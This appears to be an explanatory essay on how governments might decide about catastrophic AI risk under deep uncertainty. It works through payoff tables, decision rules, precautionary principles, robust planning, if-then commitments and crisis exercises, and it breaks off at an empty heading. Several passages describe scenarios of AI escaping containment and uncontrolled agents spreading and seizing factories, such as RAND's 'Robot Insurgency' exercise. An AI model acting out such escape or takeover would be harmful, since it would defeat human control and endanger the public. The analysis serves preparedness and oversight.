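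They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy on their products, usually by playing down the dangers. Companies still react to present harms when their brands suffer, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew.

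This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they would otherwise have received *more* attention, because interest that held steady might otherwise have grown more. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people today but do little to prevent extinction.

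The strongest form of the objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that a malaria charity prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 it received. If the charity could spend $1 billion equally well, which is doubtful, it would save about 270,000 children. An AI programme that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would match that only if the risk were at least 0.03%, even counting all eight billion people in the world. That threshold is more than a hundred times the earlier break-even point. If the risk is 1%, the programme does far better than the charity if it really removes a tenth of the risk, but worse if it removes only a thousandth. In practice, a finance ministry is more likely to be choosing between AI safety and a road scheme that saves lives at several million dollars each, and for that choice the earlier break-even point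 is the right one.

### What caution would cost

These calculations count only what a programme spends. A ban or a long delay would also forgo the good AI would have done in the meantime, which could be a great deal. Jones (2025) considers a choice between never developing AI and accepting a one-time chance that it kills everyone. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption should accept a 33% risk. For someone more cautious about gambles, the figure drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more and a lot from staying alive. But if AI also cut death rates in half, even the cautious person should accept a risk of about 25%, because for someone who counts only their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as being killed by AI.

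Many people would reject that last step. Cancer doesn't kill a patient, their children and everyone they know on the same day, so others can carry on. Governments also rarely have to choose between all of AI and none of it, so it is more useful to work out what would be lost by delaying it.

About 60 million people die in the world each year. If AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million deaths that AI would have postponed, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. If we count each death equally and include only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to break even. For someone who puts that chance at 1%, a one-year pause would have to remove two-fifths of the risk, which is a lot to expect. If there is only a 10% chance that AI would halve the death rate, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough.

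The benefits of AI are as uncertain as the danger, so anyone who promises cures should also have to say how likely they are and when they would arrive. Many precautions, such as developing prototype vaccines and monitoring wastewater, sacrifice none of these benefits because they don't delay AI.

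## Choosing when the probability is unknown

A minister who has worked out a break-even risk still has to decide whether the risk from AI is above or below it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%, more than a hundred times higher. There are several rules for choosing when estimates differ this much, and they often lead to different decisions.

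Suppose a government has three options. It can carry on as now. It can prepare, which means letting AI development continue while paying for monitoring, containment and defences against misuse. Or it can halt the development of more powerful AI. AI then turns out to be either benign or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that it would cause a catastrophe if the government carried on. The payoffs below are only illustrative, and the units are arbitrary:

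| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −1,000 |
| Prepare | 90 | −60 |
| Halt | 20 | 0 |

### Expected value over a range

If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected values are:

- **Carry on:** 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- **Prepare:** 90(1 − p) − 60p = 90 − 150p
- **Halt:** 20(1 − p) + 0p = 20 − 20p

Carrying on and preparing are equally good when 100 − 1,100p = 90 − 150p, which gives p = 10 ÷ 950, or about 1.05%. Preparing and halting are equally good when 90 − 150p = 20 − 20p, which gives p = 70 ÷ 130, or about 54%. Carrying on is therefore best when p is below about 1.05%, preparing when it is between about 1.05% and 54%, and halting when it is above about 54%.

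People who disagree a lot about the probability can therefore agree on what to do. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 50% should both prepare. So should the superforecasters and AI experts of 2022, whose median estimates for a global catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%. (Forecasters allow for the precautions they expect people to take, so the chance that AI is dangerous in the table's sense is probably somewhat higher than their figures.)

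At 0.12% and 20%, the two groups no longer agree, because the sceptics should carry on and the worried group should prepare. If 0.12% is right, preparing is worth 89.8 and carrying on 98.7, so preparing unnecessarily loses about 9. If 20% is right, preparing is worth 60 and carrying on −120, so failing to prepare loses 180. A minister who thinks one of the two figures must be right should therefore prepare if the chance that it is the higher one is at least about 5%.

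Sometimes the whole range is on one side of the break-even point. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The rule is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall.

This method assumes that the payoffs are right and that the average outcome is a good guide to a decision people make only once. It can also mislead when somebody chooses the range of probabilities to get the answer they want. For example, an adviser who leaves out every estimate above 1% ensures that the answer will be to carry on.

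### Choosing without any probability

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks regulators sometimes can't even give a range of probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

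The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He accepts that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation.

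The simplest response to complete uncertainty is to treat every possibility as equally likely. With a 50% chance of danger, carrying on is worth −450, preparing 15 and halting 10, so the government should prepare. But if an official splits "dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through misalignment", each of the three possibilities gets a third. The chance of danger rises to two-thirds, preparing is worth −10 and halting about 7, so the government should halt. The recommendation changes only because the official described the possibilities differently, which is a good reason to agree with Sunstein that the rule is arbitrary.

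Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, so it doesn't require probabilities. The worst cases are −1,000 for carrying on, −60 for preparing and 0 for halting, so a government using maximin would halt.

Under maximin, only the worst case matters. A government using it would still halt if preparing brought a benefit of a million instead of 90, or if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Sunstein describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can remove each one at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible danger that has a 90% chance of happening.

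Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended it only for situations in which people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what maximin guarantees them, and could end up with something they could hardly accept if they chose another option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly more sensible, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

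Rawls's conditions nearly hold when the government compares preparing with carrying on, because by preparing it would give up only 10 if AI is benign and avoid a fall from −60 to −1,000 if AI is dangerous. They don't hold when it compares preparing with halting, because by halting it would give up 70 if AI is benign to avoid losing 60 if AI is dangerous. Rawls's defence of maximin is therefore a good reason not to carry on but a poor reason to halt.

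A third rule, minimax regret, counts missed benefits as well as harm. An option's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff the government could have had, given how AI turned out. The best payoff is 100 if AI is benign and 0 if it is dangerous, so the regrets are:

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000 | 1,000 |
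| Prepare | 100 − 90 = 10 | 0 − (−60) = 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 80 |

Preparing has the lowest worst-case regret, so the government should prepare. Analysts use this idea in practice. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* lists regret-avoidance as one of the criteria for comparing policies such as flood walls.

Under minimax regret, a missed benefit is as bad as a harm of the same size. The choice also doesn't depend on how likely the danger is, so a government using the rule would prepare even if the chance of danger were 90%, where preparing has an expected value of −45 and halting has one of 2.

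Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose someone proposes dismantling the AI systems already in use, with payoffs of −50 if AI is benign and 30 if it is dangerous. The best payoff in the dangerous case is now 30, so the largest regret from preparing is 90. The largest regret from halting is still 80, and from dismantling it is 150. The government should therefore halt instead of preparing, even though it has rejected dismantling.

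### Precaution has risks too

Many laws and treaties use the precautionary principle instead of a payoff table. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 a conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a stronger version, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect.

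The Rio version is a good answer to an official who wants to wait until the experts agree. If we extend it to AI, it supports preparing, which costs only 10. It doesn't require halting, because it calls only for cost-effective measures. The Wingspread version leaves more room for halting because it sets no such limit on cost.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but objects to strong ones. Precautions also create risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids the precautions as well. Halting AI could delay treatments for disease, or leave the technology to a country that ignores the halt. Suppose this second risk lowers the payoff from halting to −500 if AI is dangerous. The worst case is then −500 for halting, −60 for preparing and −1,000 for doing neither, so even a government using maximin should prepare.

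Scholars have been confident and wrong about where strict precaution belongs. Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. They are a reason to ask what society would lose from a halt to AI before assuming that it would hardly miss the benefits, though they don't show that AI is safe.

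Sunstein still defends a narrower principle, which is to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of preventing a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. The probabilities may also be unknown.

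*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent harm later when that harm is irreversible and poorly understood. For AI, this could mean paying for the ability to halt development at short notice. Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is 10%, and the government could find out for certain whether it is before deciding. It would carry on if AI is benign and halt if it is dangerous, with an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is prepare, which is worth 75, so the option is worth at most 15. It is worth much less if the warning is unreliable, and nothing if the warning comes after a halt has become impossible.

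In his 2024 essay, Sunstein favours strong protective measures when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result. His position rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and he admits that decision theory can't settle the hardest cases.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

Even expected value can fail to give a usable answer if the worst outcomes are bad enough. Suppose disasters come in sizes, each ten times as bad as the last, and the smallest adds 1 to the expected loss. If each size is a hundredth as likely as the one before, the next sizes add 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.1. If each is a tenth as likely, every size adds another 1, and the total grows without limit. A distribution whose extreme outcomes stay this likely has a "fat tail".

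Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people should expect fat tails when they know little about a danger. They use past events to estimate how widely outcomes vary, but those events include few or no extreme ones. They must therefore allow for more variation than the record suggests, which raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. More data reduces this problem, but no finite amount removes it.

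Each further loss also hurts more as people get poorer. Weitzman showed that, under his assumptions, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected benefit of having a little more to consume in the future has no upper limit. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure that little more. He called this the dismal theorem.

In practice, Weitzman capped the harm by putting a finite value on society's survival. If λ is that value in multiples of a year's consumption and q is the chance of a life-ending catastrophe, his model implies that society should give up this share of its consumption to remove the danger:

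qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

For a 0.5% chance, the share is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000. Weitzman took 100 as a rough value for one person's life and presumed that the value for civilisation would be much higher. The share therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, a fellow climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In the simplified version that Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works through, it holds only if:

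risk aversion > 1 + the tail parameter

Risk aversion measures how quickly losses become more painful as people get poorer. At a value of 2, halving someone's consumption makes each further dollar matter four times as much. The tail parameter measures how quickly outcomes become less likely as consumption approaches zero, so a low value means a fat tail. Nordhaus used severe economic declines around the world to estimate this parameter and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. If it is 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4 for Weitzman's result to hold, and Weitzman used 2.

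That is decent evidence about economic collapses but much weaker evidence about AI, because the record includes wars and revolutions but no extinctions.

Nordhaus also pointed out that treating zero consumption as infinitely bad has absurd results. Society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. The worst outcomes matter to a decision only if some policy can change them. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the risk of being hit by one would not be a reason to prefer one policy over another.

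Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he accepts that capping the harm removes the infinity, but says the result is then highly sensitive to the details of the cap. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, examined three climate models and found that two don't support the theorem, while the third does for low discount rates and most ways of estimating the tail.

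Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought the problem might extend beyond the climate. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among nightmare scenarios, though he considered climate change much more critical. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify attention to extreme events. Neither argued for halting AI, and Weitzman warned that proposed solutions can also have fat tails. It is reasonable to conclude that an analyst should recalculate with much worse outcomes and tell the minister if the recommendation changes.

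### Probabilities given as ranges

A minister who doesn't trust any single estimate could simply say that the chance of danger is between 0.2% and 20%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the usual way to represent such a belief, which is as a set of probabilities, each of which the person updates when new evidence comes in. The expected values at the two ends of the minister's range are:

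| | Chance of danger 0.2% | Chance of danger 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 97.8 | −120 |
| Prepare | 89.7 | 60 |
| Halt | 20.0 | 16 |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing with a range of probabilities. A cautious minister can choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is preparing, at 60. This rule uses a probability of danger no higher than 20%, whereas ordinary maximin treats danger as certain and so leads to halting. An optimistic minister can choose the option with the highest possible expected value, which is carrying on, at 97.8.

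Another rule, maximality, is to reject an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* calls it a natural way to extend expected value to ranges. Preparing is better than halting throughout this range, so the minister can rule out halting without settling the experts' dispute. The rule leaves the other two options open, because each is better than the other in part of the range.

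The cautious rule depends heavily on the highest probability in the range, so one alarmed expert can change the decision, however many others disagree. If the minister includes an expert who says 60%, the worst expected value is 0 for preparing and 8 for halting, so the minister should halt.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, made a more basic objection, which is that people who use ranges may choose inconsistently. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 10% and 80%. They are offered two bets, one straight after the other, and know about both in advance:

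- **Bet A:** lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. But bet A is good only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. Both figures are within the range, so many rules for ranges allow the person to refuse both bets and miss the guaranteed $5. A person with a single probability who cares only about expected winnings would always accept at least one of them.

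Elga later corrected part of this argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that the objection doesn't apply to the cautious rule if the person plans ahead. They can see that after taking bet A they would also take bet B, and that the two together guarantee the $5, so they take both.

Another odd result of the same rule is that people may pay to avoid information. Suppose you have a bet on a fair coin that pays $12 for heads and loses $10 for tails, so its expected value is $1. You know only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. Before you commit, a friend who knows tomorrow's weather offers to tell you whether the coin and the weather match, meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the same as the chance of rain. If they don't, it becomes the chance of no rain, which is between 20%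 and 90%. Either way, the worst expected value of the bet is now negative, so under the rule you would refuse it, and you should pay up to $1 not to hear what your friend knows. A government using this rule might have a similar reason to refuse a study of AI risk.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend ranges against these problems. They argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also defends ranges. A range is often a more honest report of what somebody knows than a single number, so a pair of bets seems a weak reason to give it up.

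Elga's objection is still a useful warning for governments, which make many decisions about AI over several years. A ministry might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% when it refuses to fund safety research, and at 20% when it stops a hospital from using an AI system. Each decision is defensible alone, but together they give up benefits of AI without reducing the danger. Recording the probability behind each decision would make the inconsistency easier to spot.

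### Where the table is weak

The result depends on the payoffs. The government should prepare instead of carrying on if the odds that AI is dangerous are higher than 10 ÷ 940, which is the cost of preparing if AI is benign divided by the benefit of preparing if AI is dangerous. Those odds equal a chance of 1.05%. If the benefit stayed the same but preparing cost 30, the break-even chance would rise to 3.1%. If preparing cost 1, it would fall to about 0.1%. A sceptic may object more to the cost of preparing than to the estimate of the danger, so it is worth asking what they think preparing would cost.

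Choosing a value for extinction is also hard. If it is −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the government should prepare if the chance of danger is above about one in 100,000. If it is minus infinity, the government should carry on only if the chance is exactly zero, which brings back Pascal's mugging. And if preparing and halting also leave some tiny chance of extinction, all three options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation can't rank them.

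Using a finite number avoids this, but it implies, as in Jones's calculations, that a large enough benefit would justify a small risk of extinction. Many people find that offensive.

The most serious weakness is that preparing may not work. The table assumes that it always limits the loss to 60. Suppose it works with probability w if AI is dangerous, and otherwise the government suffers the full disaster and has also wasted 10, for a payoff of −1,010. The government should then prepare instead of carrying on only if the chance of danger is above 1.05% ÷ w. The band in which preparing is best gets narrower from both ends:

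| Chance that preparing works | Preparing is best when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05% to 54% |
| 50% | 2.1% to 11.6% |
| 25% | 4.2% to 8.3% |
| Below about 14% | never |

At 50%, much of the agreement between experts disappears. The superforecasters' 2.13% is only just high enough to favour preparing, while the AI experts' 12% favours halting. Minimax regret also now favours halting, because preparing and failing has a regret of 1,010, while the largest regret from halting is 80.

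There are good reasons to doubt that w is close to 100%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced AI, and finds that some new safety practices may undermine established ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies now make decisions under time pressure and use AI to help write safety documents. A well-written document may therefore no longer prove that anyone understands the system.

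Preparing is also likely to work better against an AI-assisted pandemic than against a loss of control, so a government should estimate w separately for each danger.

Halting may also fail, if other countries continue or companies break the rules. If the possibility of failure is an argument against preparing, it is also an argument against halting.

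## Building the uncertainty into a plan

Maximin, minimax regret and the other decision rules are ways to choose among fixed options. A government can usually redesign its options, and improving the "prepare" option may do more good than improving the estimate of the danger. Robert Lempert and others developed Robust Decision Making at RAND as a way to find such improvements under deep uncertainty. The goal is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

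Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, warn that this leads to gridlock when people can't agree on the forecast, and to overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. They instead start with a plan, look for futures in which it fails, and then revise it. A minister can begin this work before deciding whether the sceptics' 0.12% or the worried experts' 20% is right.

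### Frame the decision

The people with a stake in the decision first agree on four things:

1. What they don't know or can't control, such as how fast AI improves, whether containment works and whether other countries cooperate.
2. What they could do, such as carrying on, preparing or halting, with several versions of each.
3. What counts as success, such as fewer deaths, more of AI's benefits, or less public money spent.
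4. A model that links the actions and the unknowns to the results. A water agency can use a detailed simulation, while a ministry thinking about AI may have little more than a payoff table.

This step goes wrong when somebody builds a contestable judgement into the model and nobody notices. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress passed a law promising to share the largest losses. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a big attack.

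RAND's analysts varied that payment from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and ran thousands of combinations. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the law. A plan for AI could contain a similar assumption, for example that a company will switch off a profitable model as soon as an official asks.

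### Run each option through many futures

A "future" in this method is one complete set of guesses about the unknowns. Analysts usually test thousands by computer, but the payoff table is simple enough to work through by hand. In the original table, preparing cost 10 if AI was benign and limited the loss to 60 if it was dangerous. Suppose the chance of danger could be 1%, 2%, 5% or 20%, the loss despite preparing could be 60, 500 or 900, and the cost of preparing if AI is benign could be 10 or 30. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 futures. In 10 of them, preparing has a higher expected value than carrying on.

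The score of 10 out of 24 isn't the probability that preparing is right, because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely. A sceptic could lower the score by adding more futures with a 1% chance of danger, and a worried researcher could raise it by adding more at 20%. The useful result is the pattern of successes and failures, though that also depends on which futures the analysts include.

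Officials can easily choose scenarios that fit the plans they already have. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list.

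One suggestion is to choose three yes-or-no questions in advance and collect a scenario for every combination of answers, which gives eight. For AI-assisted biological attacks, the questions are whether anybody intends the harm, whether the user is authorised to use the AI that way, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. This forces planners to include an accident at an authorised laboratory as well as a terrorist with a downloaded model. The planners still choose the questions, but critics can see which ones they chose.

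### Find the conditions in which it fails

The next step is to work out what the failures have in common. At a 5% chance of danger, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If L is the loss that remains despite preparing, preparing is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05L. It is therefore the better choice if L is below 810, which means that it has to prevent only about a fifth of the harm. The same calculation at other probabilities gives:

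| Chance of danger | Preparing is better if the remaining loss is below | Share of the harm it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | never | – |
| 1% | 10 | 99% |
| 2% | 510 | 49% |
| 5% | 810 | 19% |
| 20% | 960 | 4% |

At a cost of 30 instead of 10, preparing would have to prevent 57% of the harm at a 5% chance of danger.

The argument can now move from how likely disaster is to whether a particular programme would prevent a fifth of the harm. Engineers can investigate parts of that question, for example by hiring people to attack a containment system. A sceptic who accepts a 1% chance can also use the table to make a specific objection, that the programme would have to work almost perfectly.

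Analysts can make a plan look better or worse by changing what counts as success. If success means only that humanity survives, a plan that leads to a billion deaths counts as a success. Analysts should agree on the definition before they see the results.

### Revise the option and compare the trade-offs

A RAND study of a water plan illustrates this step. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California, planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures.

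The plan was most vulnerable when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Any one of these alone did little damage. Knowing this helped the agency decide what to fix.

RAND then tested a version in which the agency kept the same early investments but compared projected supply and demand every five years, and acted if the gap passed a preset threshold. Failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years at the start reduced them to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out, so the agency chose the version with 25. That version avoided 95 failures, about 90 of them by checking and reacting rather than by building more at the start.

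Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped build support for the plan even among people who doubted climate change. That is encouraging for disputes like the one about AI, though they are judging their own work. The drop from 120 to 25 also comes from a simulation. Hydrologists understand rainfall and aquifers fairly well, and shortages usually develop slowly enough for a check every five years to catch them.

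A ministry could revise "prepare" in the same way. If the option fails mainly when AI systems escape containment, the ministry could add backup controls for power and water to limit the damage. At a 5% chance of danger, each extra unit of spending is worthwhile if it reduces the remaining loss by more than 19 units (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so 5 extra units would have to reduce it by more than 95.

### Act now where it helps in most futures

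An adaptive plan starts with actions that are worth taking whatever happens. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, gave an example of this reasoning in September 2026, when a reporter asked about Coxon's warning. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he said getting from today's risks to an existential one takes "quite significant and severe" logical leaps. He still wanted countries to strengthen their defences, and called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He worries mostly about cyberattacks, and many defences against them would also help against an AI that had escaped.

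The plan should also keep later choices open. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues that governments should prepare to regulate by building strong institutions, giving them flexible powers and making sure they get information from companies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, with a negligible burden on companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, presents this as a way to increase safety without giving up much innovation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

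These proposals should appeal to people who disagree about the probability. But their supporters have to defend the claim that the burden would be negligible. A power to halt AI development can discourage investors even if nobody uses it, and a later government might use it against a company it dislikes.

Planners can map the later choices using adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013 and that has influenced Dutch flood planning. The result looks like a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends where that policy would stop meeting its goals. Stations mark where the government could switch to another policy.

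Suppose raising its sea walls will protect a city until the sea has risen by half a metre, after which it will need a tidal barrier. If the city sells the land for the barrier to a housing developer now, it loses the option of building one later. For AI, the first step might be voluntary testing, followed by compulsory containment with government inspectors, and then a halt. Passing a law that permits a halt, and knowing where the large data centres are, would keep that last option open, as keeping the land does for the city.

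### Set signposts and triggers

A signpost is a quantity that someone tracks, and a trigger is the value at which an agreed action starts. The water agency's signpost was the gap between supply and demand, and its trigger was the preset threshold.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular trigger occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in 2024. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes his main example as an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon. In a usable version, a company might promise that if novices with its model complete the key laboratory steps twice as often as novices with a search engine, it will withhold the model until outside testers have tried for a month to get the same help despite the model's safeguards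 and failed. These numbers are invented, but a real commitment needs numbers like them because people can keep arguing about whether a model is "dangerous".

Sceptics and worried researchers can both sign such a promise. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever pass the threshold expects it to require only testing.

A trigger set at the danger point itself is useless when AI is improving quickly, because the action takes time. Suppose a government needs a year to recruit inspectors and wants them in place before AI chooses experiments 32 times as efficiently as a human expert (an arbitrary level). Jaffe and Sherburn found that this multiplier doubles about every three months. A year is four doublings, so recruitment has to start when the multiplier reaches 2, and the best model had already reached 2.3 by October 2026. If the multiplier doubled only every 14.6 months, the government could wait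 until it reached about 18.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and one model in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false. If every alarm takes a product off the market for months, companies will push hard for a looser test. It is better to start with a small step, such as a second test within a week, and to save drastic action for stronger evidence, much as astronomers do with asteroids.

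Signposts often fail because nobody is watching them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that without continuous funding and skilled staff, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Each signpost therefore needs a named person to report on it on a fixed date, and someone else to check that the report arrives.

Companies may also abandon or weaken their promises. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. This condition is understandable for a company that fears falling behind, but if every company adopts it, none has to slow down first.

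### Rehearse the response

RAND has been testing how officials would react to an AI crisis in exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Each exercise takes two hours. In *Robot Insurgency*, ten to sixteen players act as the president's senior security advisers. They first learn that a huge cyberattack, carried out through vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

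Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, summarise four runs of the scenario. The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks within days. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a much faster way to identify the attacker.

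They also looked for actions that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which equipment to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down selected systems at all. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half, and they wished someone had written a plan beforehand.

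Other scenarios exposed different gaps. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players responded to a $200 billion Chinese project to build AGI within a year and to an American company's claim that it had already done so. According to Girven, the players needed a credible way to check such a claim. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants across ten exercises faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

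European governments have tried table-top exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials handled a simulated crisis in which criminals misused a government-backed AI model. AI companies are also making worst-case plans, including for a public revolt, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

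These exercises are good at revealing which phone numbers, legal powers and plans are missing. They are not evidence that the crises are likely, because the organisers chose them. Asking players which capabilities they would like also almost guarantees a long list, since no player has to pay for it. RAND's funders for this work include several donors known for worrying about AI, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. A sceptic could add balance by writing a scenario in which the government shuts down hospitals over a false alarm.

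### Price the loss in advance

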